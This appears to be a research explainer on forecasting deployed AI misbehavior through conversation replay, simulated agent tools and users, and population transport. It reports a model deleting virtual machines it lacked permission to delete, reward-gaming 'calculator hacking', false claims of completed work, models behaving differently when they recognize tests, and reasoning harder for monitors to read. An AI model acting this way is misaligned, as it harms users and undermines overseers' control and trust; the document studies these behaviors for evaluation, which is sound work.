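| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 categories (p = 0.13) |
| April 20, before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

To calculate a p-value, they took the difference between the two forecasts' scores in each category and reversed its sign in every possible combination of categories. Nine categories give 512 combinations. Before the corrections, 3 of them favored the simulation at least as strongly as the real result did, compared with 24 afterward.

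The final p-value of 0.047 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers say that nobody should call the result confirmatory. A preregistered test limits false positives only if the analysis is settled before anyone sees the data. Once people know the outcome, it can affect which mistakes they look for and when they stop looking. The corrections here counted against the researchers' own method, so there is little reason to suspect bias, but the test's limit on false positives is no longer guaranteed.

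The first row matters most for a release decision because it contains the only forecasts that OpenAI made before GPT-5.4 went into use. Those forecasts did not significantly beat either rival. The April forecasts are a fair test of the improved method, since nobody had seen the answers, but they were made too late to inform the release.

### Old prefixes or an unrealistic environment

A forecast can fail because the new model meets different conversations, or because the simulation differs from the real product. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes, r(5.4 → 5.4) for its simulated rate on its own prefixes, and r(5.4) for its real rate. Then:

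r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor on the right is the error from old prefixes, since both of its rates use the same model and simulated environment. The second is the error from the simulated environment, since both of its rates use GPT-5.4's own conversations. If a simulation gave 20 incidents per 100,000 on old prefixes and 30 on new ones, and the real rate was 60, old prefixes would make the forecast too low by a factor of 1.5 and the simulated environment would make it too low by a further factor of 2. If the real rate was 20 instead, the two errors would cancel and the forecast would match the real rate.

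The environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this mismatch.

This is encouraging because a developer can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what users will do. But the finding comes from one release, in which a model replaced a closely related one in the same product. The researchers caution that it is not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

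Misbehavior rates also drift while a model is in use. In the median category, they varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may cause some of the drift. The researchers sampled prefixes from a long period, and they now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

A developer can test the environment before a release by replaying the logged model on its own conversations and comparing the resulting rates with that model's real rates. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but several of those for misaligned behavior were too large to be due to chance.

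For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also compared simulations of two models on the same prefixes, instead of comparing a simulation with real rates. This cancels any error that affects both models equally. The comparison predicted about 40% more disallowed sexual content and 40% fewer bad replies about mental health, with little overall change. OpenAI counted a difference as significant at p < 0.1 and did not adjust for the number of categories, so testing ten categories would produce about one false positive even if nothing had changed.

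Improving the simulation has made it harder to check how accurate its forecasts have been. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI forecast that 56 of every 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy. By July the method had changed so much that OpenAI could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the outcomes. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecast 8.6 per 100,000 but reported no significant change in harassment from GPT-5.5, so most of the drop probably comes from the way OpenAI measured.

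### Simulating an agent's tools

A chatbot that only writes text needs little from its environment, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses, so the candidate never used a live system. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had originally done the tasks, and GPT-5.5 was the candidate.

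The tool simulator could draw on four kinds of information:

- The original run. If the candidate makes the same call as the old model, it can get the same response, including any temporary failure. This helps less when the candidate takes a different path.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can execute commands that need no outside connection.
- A database of tool calls and responses from other conversations, which shows what real responses look like.
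- Read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the same prefix with two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to choose the real one. The judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of this information, and 49.5% of the time when it used all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A judge may be guessing only because it is a poor judge. To try to prevent this, the researchers alternated between improving the judge's prompt and the simulator's prompt over eight rounds. In a later test for GPT-5.6 Sol, with that model as the judge, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42% of the time. Both the judge and the candidate had changed, so the lower figure may reflect a sharper judge, a less realistic simulation, or both.

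Fooling a judge is also only indirect evidence that the forecasts will be right. A simulated tool could look entirely natural and still fail less often than a real one, and the researchers note that unexpected failures often lead to misbehavior. A more relevant result is that GPT-5.4, replayed on its own tasks, misbehaved at close to its real rates, though OpenAI describes the differences as only just within the margin of error.

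The forecasts for agents have had one informal check. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI monitored the model's use inside the company and found an increase of similar size. In one incident, the model could not find three virtual machines that it had permission to delete, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others. Some of the prefixes came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which weakens the check.

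A simulation of GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks produced about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol received. OpenAI also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor, so some of the drop could come from misbehavior that the monitor missed.

Replaying only the last stage of a task may also miss harm that builds up gradually. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents, and now says evaluations should match real tasks in length as well as variety.

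### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users. According to OpenAI, this evaluation awareness has affected the results of some alignment tests. Real prefixes should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented ones. To check this, Williams and colleagues compared real GPT-5.2 conversations, replays of GPT-5.2 on its own prefixes, and traditional tests.

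| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning says that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

Most of the traditional tests had obvious formatting features that identified them as tests, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. In most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests, people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

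The first row shows that GPT-5.2 did not find replayed conversations more suspicious than real ones, but a model might still be able to tell them apart. Judging whether a single conversation looks like a test is harder than picking the real one from a pair, and GPT-5.4 picked correctly 88% of the time when the simulated tools were crude.

The comparison also left out a clue present in real forecasts, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, while a candidate continues another model's and might notice the unfamiliar style. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is somewhat reassuring. When continuing GPT-5.2's prefixes, GPT-5.4 said it was in an evaluation 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use. But a model could notice the difference without mentioning it.

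In the simulation, GPT-5.2 mentioned tests slightly less often than in real use. In a forum thread where Williams and colleagues presented the method, one commenter attributed this to tool errors and other surprises, which can make a model suspect a test even when talking to a real user. Another asked whether the conversations that arouse suspicion are the same ones that matter for safety. The averages don't show whether they are. If a model is suspicious in only 5% of conversations, but those conversations include most of the dangerous requests, the forecast for dangerous requests could still be too low.

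### Public conversations for outside auditors

Researchers outside a laboratory can run many of its models but cannot see its logs. WildChat, a set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, might serve as a substitute. Its users let researchers publish their conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to forecast how often each model would misbehave in ChatGPT. The forecasts missed the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In about 64% of comparisons where two models differed, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified the one that would misbehave less.

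*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. WildChat prompts also elicited GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate, although nothing like it could have been in the original conversations. An auditor can therefore use old prompts to discover faults specific to a new model, at least when the faults are common.

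The public data are much weaker for behavior involving tools and long tasks. In six such categories, including fabricated facts and false claims of completed work, errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Short conversations help because an old model has written little of the prefix, but they contain few of the situations in which an agent goes wrong.

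Outside auditors usually cannot read a model's full chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behavior rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a fact.

They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four laboratories, using GPT-5.4 to check each reply for anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal how a model will behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also consider another explanation, that common faults such as factual errors drive both scores.

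WildChat may not predict real rates as well for other laboratories' models, because its conversations came from ChatGPT users and the researchers could check the forecasts only against ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 might also have favored models trained to follow OpenAI's policies. Replacing it with an older OpenAI model, o3, barely changed the ranking, but o3 could have the same preference.

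## Learned simulators of users

In the helpline example, replay forecast 31 incidents per 10,000 replies instead of the true 79 because the recorded users were responding to a different model. A user simulator can supply the missing reactions to the candidate's replies. It models the user terms, P(uₜ | hₜ₋₁), and takes turns with the candidate until the conversation ends. The logged model opened with advice in 10% of conversations, so the logs contain some evidence of how users react to advice. A simulator that learned this reaction correctly would apply it to the 90% of conversations that the candidate opens with advice, and the forecast would rise to 79.

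### A test at YouTube Music

Users are easier to simulate when they only click. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov et al., 2024) simulates people joining YouTube Music. The app shows new users a scrolling list of artists, and they select the ones they like and press "Done". An algorithm uses their selections so far to choose which artists to show next. Live trials of new algorithms are risky because each person joins only once, so someone who gets a bad version can't repeat the process with a better one.

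The simulator consists of two recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. The first generates a user with a location, a device and a list of favorite artists. For each artist on the list, the second determines whether the user selects that artist and whether they continue. The simulated users interacted with the real production system through test accounts.

A simulator trained on sessions with only one algorithm may learn user habits that only that algorithm produces. The researchers' general approach is to train on sessions from several algorithms, which together put users in a wider range of situations. Their main test was harder because they trained the simulator only on sessions with the old algorithm, then forecast the effect of a new one that favored artists with a high predicted chance of selection.

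| Effect of the new algorithm | Users | Change in artists selected | Change in artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live experiment | 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation came closer to the eventual result than the live experiment did. Its confidence intervals (in parentheses) are narrow because it is easy to simulate many users. Simulating more would narrow them further without making the simulator more like real people, and Hsu and colleagues point out that errors in the user model need a separate measure of uncertainty. The effects were also small, and for selections even the launch data are compatible with no change.

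The team next simulated nine settings of a second algorithm and tried three of them on real users. The simulation ranked these three by selections in the same order as the full trial did. When the researchers split the trial's data into thirds to imitate smaller experiments, only one of the thirds gave that order. The simulation got the order wrong for the number of artists shown, and all of these differences were within the margin of error. The researchers attribute their success to varied data and to new algorithms that were not radically different from the old ones.

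New users have no listening history, so the team inferred their favorite artists from what they played in the weeks after joining. The old algorithm had partly shaped what they played, because the artists a user selected influenced what the app recommended next. The researchers expect this influence to fade as people search and explore. To the extent that it persists, the simulator treats an effect of the old algorithm as a fixed trait of the user. The same problem is more serious in simulators of conversation.

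### How developers build simulated users

A simulated chatbot user has to write messages instead of making yes-or-no choices. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, compare three common ways to build one from a language model:

- Prompting: the developer gives a general-purpose model a goal, the conversation so far and some instructions, such as to avoid being wordy and to leave if annoyed.
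- Prompting with examples: before each message, the system finds the three recorded conversations most similar to the current one and adds them to the prompt.
- Fine-tuning: the developer trains the model further on recorded conversations, so that it learns to predict each user message from everything before it.

Prompting a model to play the user is the easiest approach, but most available models have been trained to be good assistants, which makes them unusually clear and patient as users. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that better assistants made worse simulated users. They instead fine-tuned a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, on about 344,000 WildChat conversations. The model learned to write the user's messages and to produce a marker when a real user would have left. GPT-4o's success rate on coding and math problems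 was 74.6% with a prompted simulator and 57.4% with the fine-tuned one.

A lower figure is not necessarily more accurate, but comparisons with people also suggest that prompted simulators are too easy to deal with. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) finds that simulated users cause less friction than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0 for fidelity, compared with 92.7 for people.

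Evaluators often want to steer a simulator toward a particular kind of conversation, such as one with a user who has forgotten her passport number or is losing patience. This requires labels in the training data. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o read each complete conversation and summarize what the user wanted. They kept the summaries general because a simulator given a full description repeated it. A general goal probably depends little on how the assistant behaved, but other labels depend on it heavily.

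### Labels that reveal the ending

Tennenholtz and colleagues define what a steerable simulator should do. Let z be the label that steers it. The probability of a simulated conversation with the candidate is then:

P_sim(conversation | z) = ∏ₜ P_sim(uₜ | hₜ₋₁, z) × π\*(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, uₜ)

The simulator should match P(uₜ | hₜ₋₁, z), the distribution of what real users with label z write next after history hₜ₋₁. It should still match this distribution when it interacts with a model that was not in the logs.

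In the usual method, a language model reads each logged conversation to the end and assigns a label such as "user became frustrated". The developer fine-tunes the simulator to write each user message given this label, then supplies the label when testing a new model. But some users became frustrated because the logged model gave them bad answers. The simulator learns that users with this label write angry messages, so it will send them to the new model even when its answers are good.

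The paper illustrates this look-ahead bias with a shopping assistant. A user makes a vague request, and the assistant recommends item 0 or item 1. The user then either buys it or leaves, and the label records which. Users buy item 1 in 80% of the cases where it is recommended, and item 0 in 20%. The logged assistant recommended each item half the time, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase.

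Now suppose a new assistant always recommends item 1, and its true success rate is 0.8. The simulation first draws each user's label at the rate found in the logs, so half of the simulated users are labeled "bought". These users buy whatever the assistant recommends, because everyone with that label in the logs bought something, while the other half always leave. The simulated success rate is therefore 0.5, and improving the assistant cannot change it.

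The size of the error depends on how much the recommendation changed the probability of the label. The probability of a purchase was 0.5 in the logs before the recommendation and 0.8 after a recommendation of item 1. The bias factor is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so the simulation gives 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

The first theorem in the paper extends this to conversations of any length:

P_sim(conversation) / P(conversation) = E[ ∏ₜ P(z | hₜ₋₁, uₜ) / P(z | hₜ₋₁, uₜ, aₜ) ]

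The probabilities on the right come from the logged model's conversations, and the average is over the labels that the annotator might give to this conversation. Each factor compares the probability of the label just before the model's reply with its probability just after. If no reply affects the label, every factor is 1 and the simulation is correct. The candidate model does not appear on the right-hand side, so the error in a given conversation is the same for every candidate.

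Backtesting the overall success rate can miss this bias. If the developer runs the simulator with the old shopping assistant, the simulated success rate is 0.5, which is correct, but the simulator wrongly shows each of the two items selling half the time. A developer who relies only on this check will therefore approve a simulator that cannot distinguish a good assistant from a bad one.

### How the error grows with length

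A second example from the paper shows what goes wrong when an evaluator wants to study only conversations with a certain label, such as those that end in success. Users make request A or request B equally often. With the logged assistant, request A always succeeds and request B succeeds half the time, so two thirds of successful conversations begin with A. A stricter new assistant satisfies half of A requests and a tenth of B requests, so five sixths of its successful conversations begin with A. When the evaluator asks the simulator for successful conversations, it will still begin two thirds of them with A.

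To correct this, the evaluator would have to weight conversations that begin with A by (5/6)/(2/3) = 1.25 and the others by (1/6)/(1/3) = 0.5. Every further user message brings another weight of this kind, and the weight W of a whole conversation is their product:

W = ∏ₜ P\*(uₜ | hₜ₋₁, z) / P_sim(uₜ | hₜ₋₁, z)

P\* is the distribution of users' messages in the candidate's conversations with label z. The second theorem states that if the variance of the weight at each turn is at least some positive number η, then over T turns:

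Var(W) ≥ (1 + η)ᵀ − 1

In the example, η is (2/3) × 0.25² + (1/3) × 0.5² = 0.125. If every turn were like this one, the variance after ten turns would be at least 2.25, and 1,000 simulated conversations would contain no more information than about 308 correct ones, or about 95 after 20 turns. The same exponential growth makes importance weights fail in off-policy evaluation. Tennenholtz and colleagues call it controllability collapse, and it affects even a simulator that has learned the labeled logs perfectly.

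The weights are also unavailable in practice, because computing them would require conversations between the candidate and real users. An evaluator will normally take an unweighted average over the simulated conversations. This average will look stable but reflect the wrong mix of conversations.

The lower bound depends on a condition that the paper treats as a guaranteed result of changing the assistant, which seems too strong. If the new assistant had halved both success rates, to 50% and 25%, two thirds of its successful conversations would still begin with A, and η would be zero. The collapse occurs when changing the model alters which users end up with the label, and keeps doing so turn after turn.

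### Three remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to use only labels that describe the user before the conversation starts, such as age, goal or familiarity with computers. No reply can change these, so every bias factor is 1. The evaluator can still request an impatient user, but gives up control over how the conversation goes, including whether the user ends up frustrated.

A second remedy replaces the single label with a state that changes from turn to turn. During training, an annotator reads each conversation only up to the user's latest message and describes the user's mood, mental effort and what the user really wants. The simulator learns to write this state first and then the message. Since the state never depends on later replies, it cannot leak information about them. But because the simulator generates the state, the evaluator loses control over long-term patterns.

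Evaluators can regain some control by combining these two methods. They set a starting mood and a profile, which is a set of rules for how the mood responds to events. A low-patience profile might specify that repeated misunderstandings quickly use up the user's goodwill. Frustration then appears only if the assistant causes it. To produce a particular outcome, evaluators have to search for a starting mood and profile that lead to it, and Tennenholtz and colleagues leave automating that search to future work.

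The third remedy keeps whole-conversation labels but also gives the simulator information about the assistant, usually by including the assistant's system prompt in the training data. The simulator can then learn that users who become frustrated with a terse assistant behave differently from those who become frustrated with a rambling one. This remedy preserves the most control but offers no guarantee. It requires logs from many assistants, a simulator that generalizes correctly to an assistant it wasn't trained on, and a description of the candidate that captures what is new about it. If a developer retrains a model and leaves its system prompt unchanged, the prompt won't reflect the difference. The paper suggests summarizing an assistant's observed behavior when its prompt is hidden, which might help here too.

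### How the remedies performed

Tennenholtz and colleagues first tested simulators on WildChat without changing the assistant. All the trained simulators in this table were versions of Google's Gemini 2.5.

| | People | No label | Whole-conversation label | Turn-by-turn state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User turns per conversation | 4.31 | 3.55 | 7.37 | 4.78 |
| Words per turn | 113.3 | 85.6 | 81.4 | 109.5 |
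| Conversations with highly detailed requests | 11.5% | 11.3% | 24.5% | 21.1% |
| Conversations that refine a request step by step | 48.4% | 32.3% | 28.7% | 30.2% |
| Conversations that leave the task unresolved | 85.4% | 91.1% | 83.2% | 76.8% |

The standard simulator, which received a summary of the whole conversation, made conversations about 70% longer, according to the researchers because it kept going until everything in the summary had happened. The turn-by-turn simulator came much closer to the human length. With Qwen3, another family of models, the standard simulator averaged 6.92 turns and the turn-by-turn simulator averaged 5.06, so the pattern is not specific to Gemini.

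The paper presents the turn-by-turn simulator as resolving the distortions, but the table supports this only for the length of conversations and messages. The turn-by-turn simulator wrote highly detailed requests almost as often as the standard simulator and refined them about as rarely. The simulator without a label was closer to people on both measures. Look-ahead bias may not be the only cause of overly detailed requests. Naous and colleagues found that simulators given very full descriptions repeated them. A simulator that does this would write overly detailed requests even if every detail in its description had been true before the conversation began.

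A second experiment tested a change of assistant, the case that matters most for an unreleased model. Meshi and colleagues had created a suitable dataset by paying participants to shop for clothes with either a helpful or a deliberately unhelpful assistant. They ask whether a simulator trained on one assistant reacts realistically to another, and report that fine-tuned simulators adapted better than prompted ones, although none was fully realistic. Tennenholtz and colleagues added ten new assistant personalities to the dataset. They trained simulators on conversations about footwear with nine assistants and tested them on four others.

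One of the four was an "efficient matchmaker" that gave extremely short answers. Real users wrote 11.7 words per turn to it, and 11.9% of their conversations showed negative sentiment. The standard simulator wrote 25.4 words per turn, with negative sentiment in 26.8% of conversations. A simulator with both turn-by-turn states and the assistant's prompt wrote 11.8 words per turn, with negative sentiment in 12.2%. With a long-winded "domain expert", the standard simulator wrote less than real users did, at 8.8 words per turn compared with 12.0.

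To test the second theorem, the researchers calculated the variance between conversations in the total number of words the simulated user wrote, then divided it by the same variance for real users. A ratio of 1 is ideal.

| Simulator | 2 turns | 5 turns | 6 or more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation label | 1.76 | 4.89 | 7.19 |
| Whole-conversation label and assistant's prompt | 1.28 | 1.81 | 2.14 |
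| Turn-by-turn state | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.44 |
| Turn-by-turn state and assistant's prompt | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.07 |

The ratio for the standard simulator grew by a factor of about 1.42 with each turn, as expected from the theorem. But the theorem is about the weights W, and word counts are only a stand-in for them. A simulator that is far too wordy with one assistant and too brief with another would also produce a high ratio. The estimates for long conversations are also imprecise. The 95% interval around 7.19 is 1.18 to 16.27, which overlaps the interval around 1.07 (0.93 to 1.57).

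The researchers also estimated the weights more directly, using two classifiers that predicted the final label from a partial conversation. One had learned from the training assistants and the other from the held-out ones. After five turns, the variance of the weights was 5.14 for the standard simulator and 0.05 for the best alternative. This comparison is less decisive than it looks. The researchers calculated the weights for the turn-by-turn simulators with respect to their changing states instead of a final label, and the theory already predicts zero variance for such states.

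Their last test comes closest to forecasting how an assistant will perform. It measured how often users became frustrated with each held-out assistant.

| Share of users who became frustrated | People | Label "ends frustrated" | Average profile | Low-patience profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
| Efficient matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
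| Empathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

The outcome label made all four assistants look equally bad. With the average profile, the simulated rates were slightly too high for every assistant but correctly separated the two more irritating assistants from the other two. The low-patience profile separated the two pairs much more clearly, but nobody has checked its figures against real impatient shoppers. A developer would also need to know how common such shoppers are before using these figures in an overall forecast.

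In all of these experiments, the simulators interacted with proxy agents, which were models fine-tuned to imitate the assistants that people had used. Some of the differences between simulated and real users could therefore come from the proxies. The experiments measured how closely the simulators resembled shoppers and chatbot users, but none compared a simulated misbehavior rate with a real one.

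### Simulated communities

In an online community, people respond to one another as well as to the system, so a change in the rules can have indirect effects that do not appear in logs. *If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues, 2026) studies bans on accounts that spread unreliable information. A common way to estimate the effect of a ban is to delete the banned users' posts from old data and see what remains. Like replay, this method leaves everyone else's behavior unchanged.

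The researchers built a simulator with statistical rules instead of language models and fitted it to about 820,000 Twitter posts and reshares about vaccines in Italy. They tested removing the five accounts that a detection method ranked worst. Deleting those accounts' posts after the simulation cut the share of low-quality content by 7.5 percentage points. Banning the accounts during the simulation cut it by only 5.9 points, because the remaining users reshared other low-quality posts instead. With a second effective detection method, this change in resharing removed about 12% of the benefit estimated by deleting posts afterward.

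The simulator reproduced the effect of deleting posts from the real data, but this does not validate how it models people's reactions to a ban. The size of the simulated reaction depends on the simulator's rules, and the study did not compare it with what happened after real bans.

Many recent simulations use language models to play the members of a community, and their designers usually argue that the behavior looks believable. *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) objects that believable behavior does not show that a rule caused an outcome. It proposes that researchers report two probabilities, each for a different question.

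Their example is a bot that replies to the first uncivil message in a thread. X = 1 means the bot is absent, and Y = 1 means the thread escalates to severe harassment. In an invented study of 1,000 threads, 30% escalate without the bot (p₁) and 8% with it (p₀).

- The probability of necessity applies to threads that escalated without the bot. It is the chance that such a thread would have stayed civil with the bot: 1 − p₀/p₁ = 1 − 0.08/0.30 = 0.73. A moderator who is reviewing an incident needs this figure.
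- The probability of sufficiency applies to threads that stayed civil with the bot. It is the chance that such a thread would have escalated without it: 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) = 1 − 0.70/0.92 = 0.24. A designer who is deciding whether to use the bot everywhere needs this one.

The bot would have prevented most escalations but was unnecessary in most civil threads. Goyal and colleagues conclude that it may be most useful in threads that show early signs of trouble.

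Both figures are strictly counterfactual, so the two escalation rates alone cannot determine them. The first assumption required is exogeneity, meaning that nothing that affects escalation also determines which threads get the bot. Real communities often violate this, for instance by adopting stricter rules because they have more harassment. In a simulation it holds automatically, because the researcher decides where the bot appears.

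The second assumption is monotonicity, which means that the bot never causes an escalation. This may be false if some people find the bot patronizing. If it is false, the formulas give only lower bounds. In the example, the bot might cause every escalation that occurs in its presence, so the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0.73 to 1, and the probability of sufficiency anywhere from 0.24 to 0.33. Researchers can look for violations by running each thread many times with and without the bot and checking whether the bot makes any thread worse.

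Even when both assumptions hold, the results are true only of the simulated community. Goyal and colleagues call them "simulator-conditional" and want researchers to report them that way. They consider a simulator good enough for a decision if its two rates, p₀ and p₁, are close to the real ones for the intervention and outcome in question. That standard may be too low for estimating the two probabilities, because a simulator can match both rates and still be wrong about which threads the bot helps, as in the two coin worlds.

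The paper recommends testing simulators on interventions whose real effects are already known, but it contains no experiment. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*. They had GPT-4o-mini play 13,835 users of a Twitter-like site and added two or four news posts to each feed of 40. The share of news among the posts these simulated users engaged with rose by 6.6 and 11.0 percentage points, respectively. In an earlier field experiment on YouTube, showing people more news had raised the share of news among the videos they watched by 16.3 points.

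The raw effects differed, but so did the amount of added news. The effect per percentage point of extra news in the feed was 1.33 points with two posts and 1.11 with four, compared with 1.36 in the field experiment. The agreement is encouraging, although the two studies measured different behavior on different platforms.

Li and colleagues found a much larger effect when they moved two news posts to the top of the feed. Simulated users engaged with news more than four times as often as when the feed contained four news posts in random positions. No comparable human study exists. One reason to doubt the size of this effect is that the language model received all 40 posts in a single prompt, whereas a person scrolls through a feed. In the unmodified feed, 70% of the model's engagement went to the first three posts.

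## User populations the logs do not cover

A simulator that reproduces the helpline's past users perfectly can still give the wrong misbehavior rate for its future users. The charity may start serving a hospital's patients, open in another country, or attract new kinds of users. Applying a causal conclusion from the population studied to a different one is called transport, and *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) works out when this is justified.

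### Reweighting known kinds of user

As before, the helpline's logged model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 replies to routine users and 20 of every 1,000 replies to distressed users, or 2.9 per 1,000 overall when distressed users receive 10% of replies. If the hospital's referrals raise that share to 40%, the rate becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 8.6 per 1,000. The general formula is:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

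Here x is the choice of model, y is misbehavior and z is the kind of user. The asterisk marks the new population, not the candidate model. The first factor comes from the old population and the second from the new one, so the charity doesn't need any conversations with the hospital's patients. It only needs to know how many of them are distressed, which the hospital's intake records might show.

Demographers have used this calculation for a century. Pearl and Bareinboim's contribution is a way to tell when it is valid. They add a node S to the causal diagram and draw an arrow from S to every variable that might come about differently in the two populations. The result is a selection diagram. The simplest one for the helpline is:

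```
S → K → Y ← X
```

The arrow from S to K (the kind of user) means that the two populations can have different shares of distressed users. The diagram has no arrow from S to Y because we assume that the model misbehaves as often with a distressed patient from the hospital as with a distressed user in the logs. Reweighting by a set of variables gives the right answer if the developer has measured them, the choice of model cannot affect them, and they block every path from S to Y. K meets these conditions in the diagram.

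The hospital's patients might also ask how their medicines interact. The model would then misbehave more often with them than with equally distressed users in the logs. S would need an arrow to Y, and the figure of 20 per 1,000 would no longer apply. If S points to every variable, nothing learned from the old population carries over.

Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A developer who warns that new users may differ has declared a threat. To draw the diagram, the developer must also state what they assume stays the same.

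### When the logs do not record distress

Suppose the charity never recorded who was distressed but did record each user's language. In the logs, 80% of replies go to people writing in English, of whom 5% are distressed, and 20% go to people writing in Spanish, of whom 30% are distressed. The misbehavior rate is therefore 1.95 per 1,000 in English and 6.7 per 1,000 in Spanish. Reweighting these rates to match a new mix of languages can fail in several ways.

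| Population | Replies in Spanish | Replies to distressed users | Estimate reweighted by language | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original users | 20% | 10% | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| After a Spanish radio station advertises the opening hours | 50% | 10% | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| After a hospital refers mostly English-speaking patients | 20% | 40% | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| After more distressed people of both languages write in | 33% | 40% | 3.5 | 8.6 |

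The model's behavior with each kind of user stays the same across populations, but the share of distressed people among those who write in a given language changes. Language itself has no effect on misbehavior in this example and is only a proxy for distress. Country would fail for the same reason if it were a proxy for distress or for anything else the charity had not measured.

Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of applying the results of a Los Angeles medical trial to New York. Age affects how people respond to the treatment, but the researchers have measured only language proficiency, which is higher in New York. If New Yorkers are the same age but learn the language younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting it by proficiency would make it wrong. If New Yorkers are older, the unadjusted result is wrong. The recorded data fit both explanations equally well,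 so the researchers have to know why the populations differ to decide whether to reweight.

Labeling a sample of old conversations for distress helps only if that knowledge is available. The labels would show that 60% of replies to distressed users are in Spanish, compared with about 16% of replies to routine users. If those percentages still hold, a new Spanish share of 33% implies that 40% of replies go to distressed users, which gives the correct rate of 8.6. After the radio campaign, the same calculation would put the share of replies going to distressed users at 78%. Labeling a sample of the new conversations avoids the problem because it measures P\*(z) directly.

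Another mistake is to reweight by something the model influences, such as conversation length. The charity might find that the hospital's patients have longer conversations with the logged model, and give long conversations more weight when it forecasts the candidate's rate. But the candidate may have shorter conversations with the same patients. The charity would therefore have to use P\*(z | do(x)) in the formula, which is the mix of lengths the candidate would produce in the new population.

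### Why a simulator needs the new mix

A change in the mix of users changes how the average user continues a conversation, even if each kind of user behaves as before. The user term P(uₜ | hₜ₋₁) averages over kinds of user, weighting each by its probability given the conversation so far, which depends on the mix. In the earlier example, where one user in ten is distressed, 62.5% of the people who open with "I can't sleep" are distressed. If four users in ten are distressed, this rises to 91%. The share of these people who respond to a breathing exercise by saying they are in danger should then rise from 25% to 36%, but a simulator fitted to the old logs will still produce this response 25% of the time.

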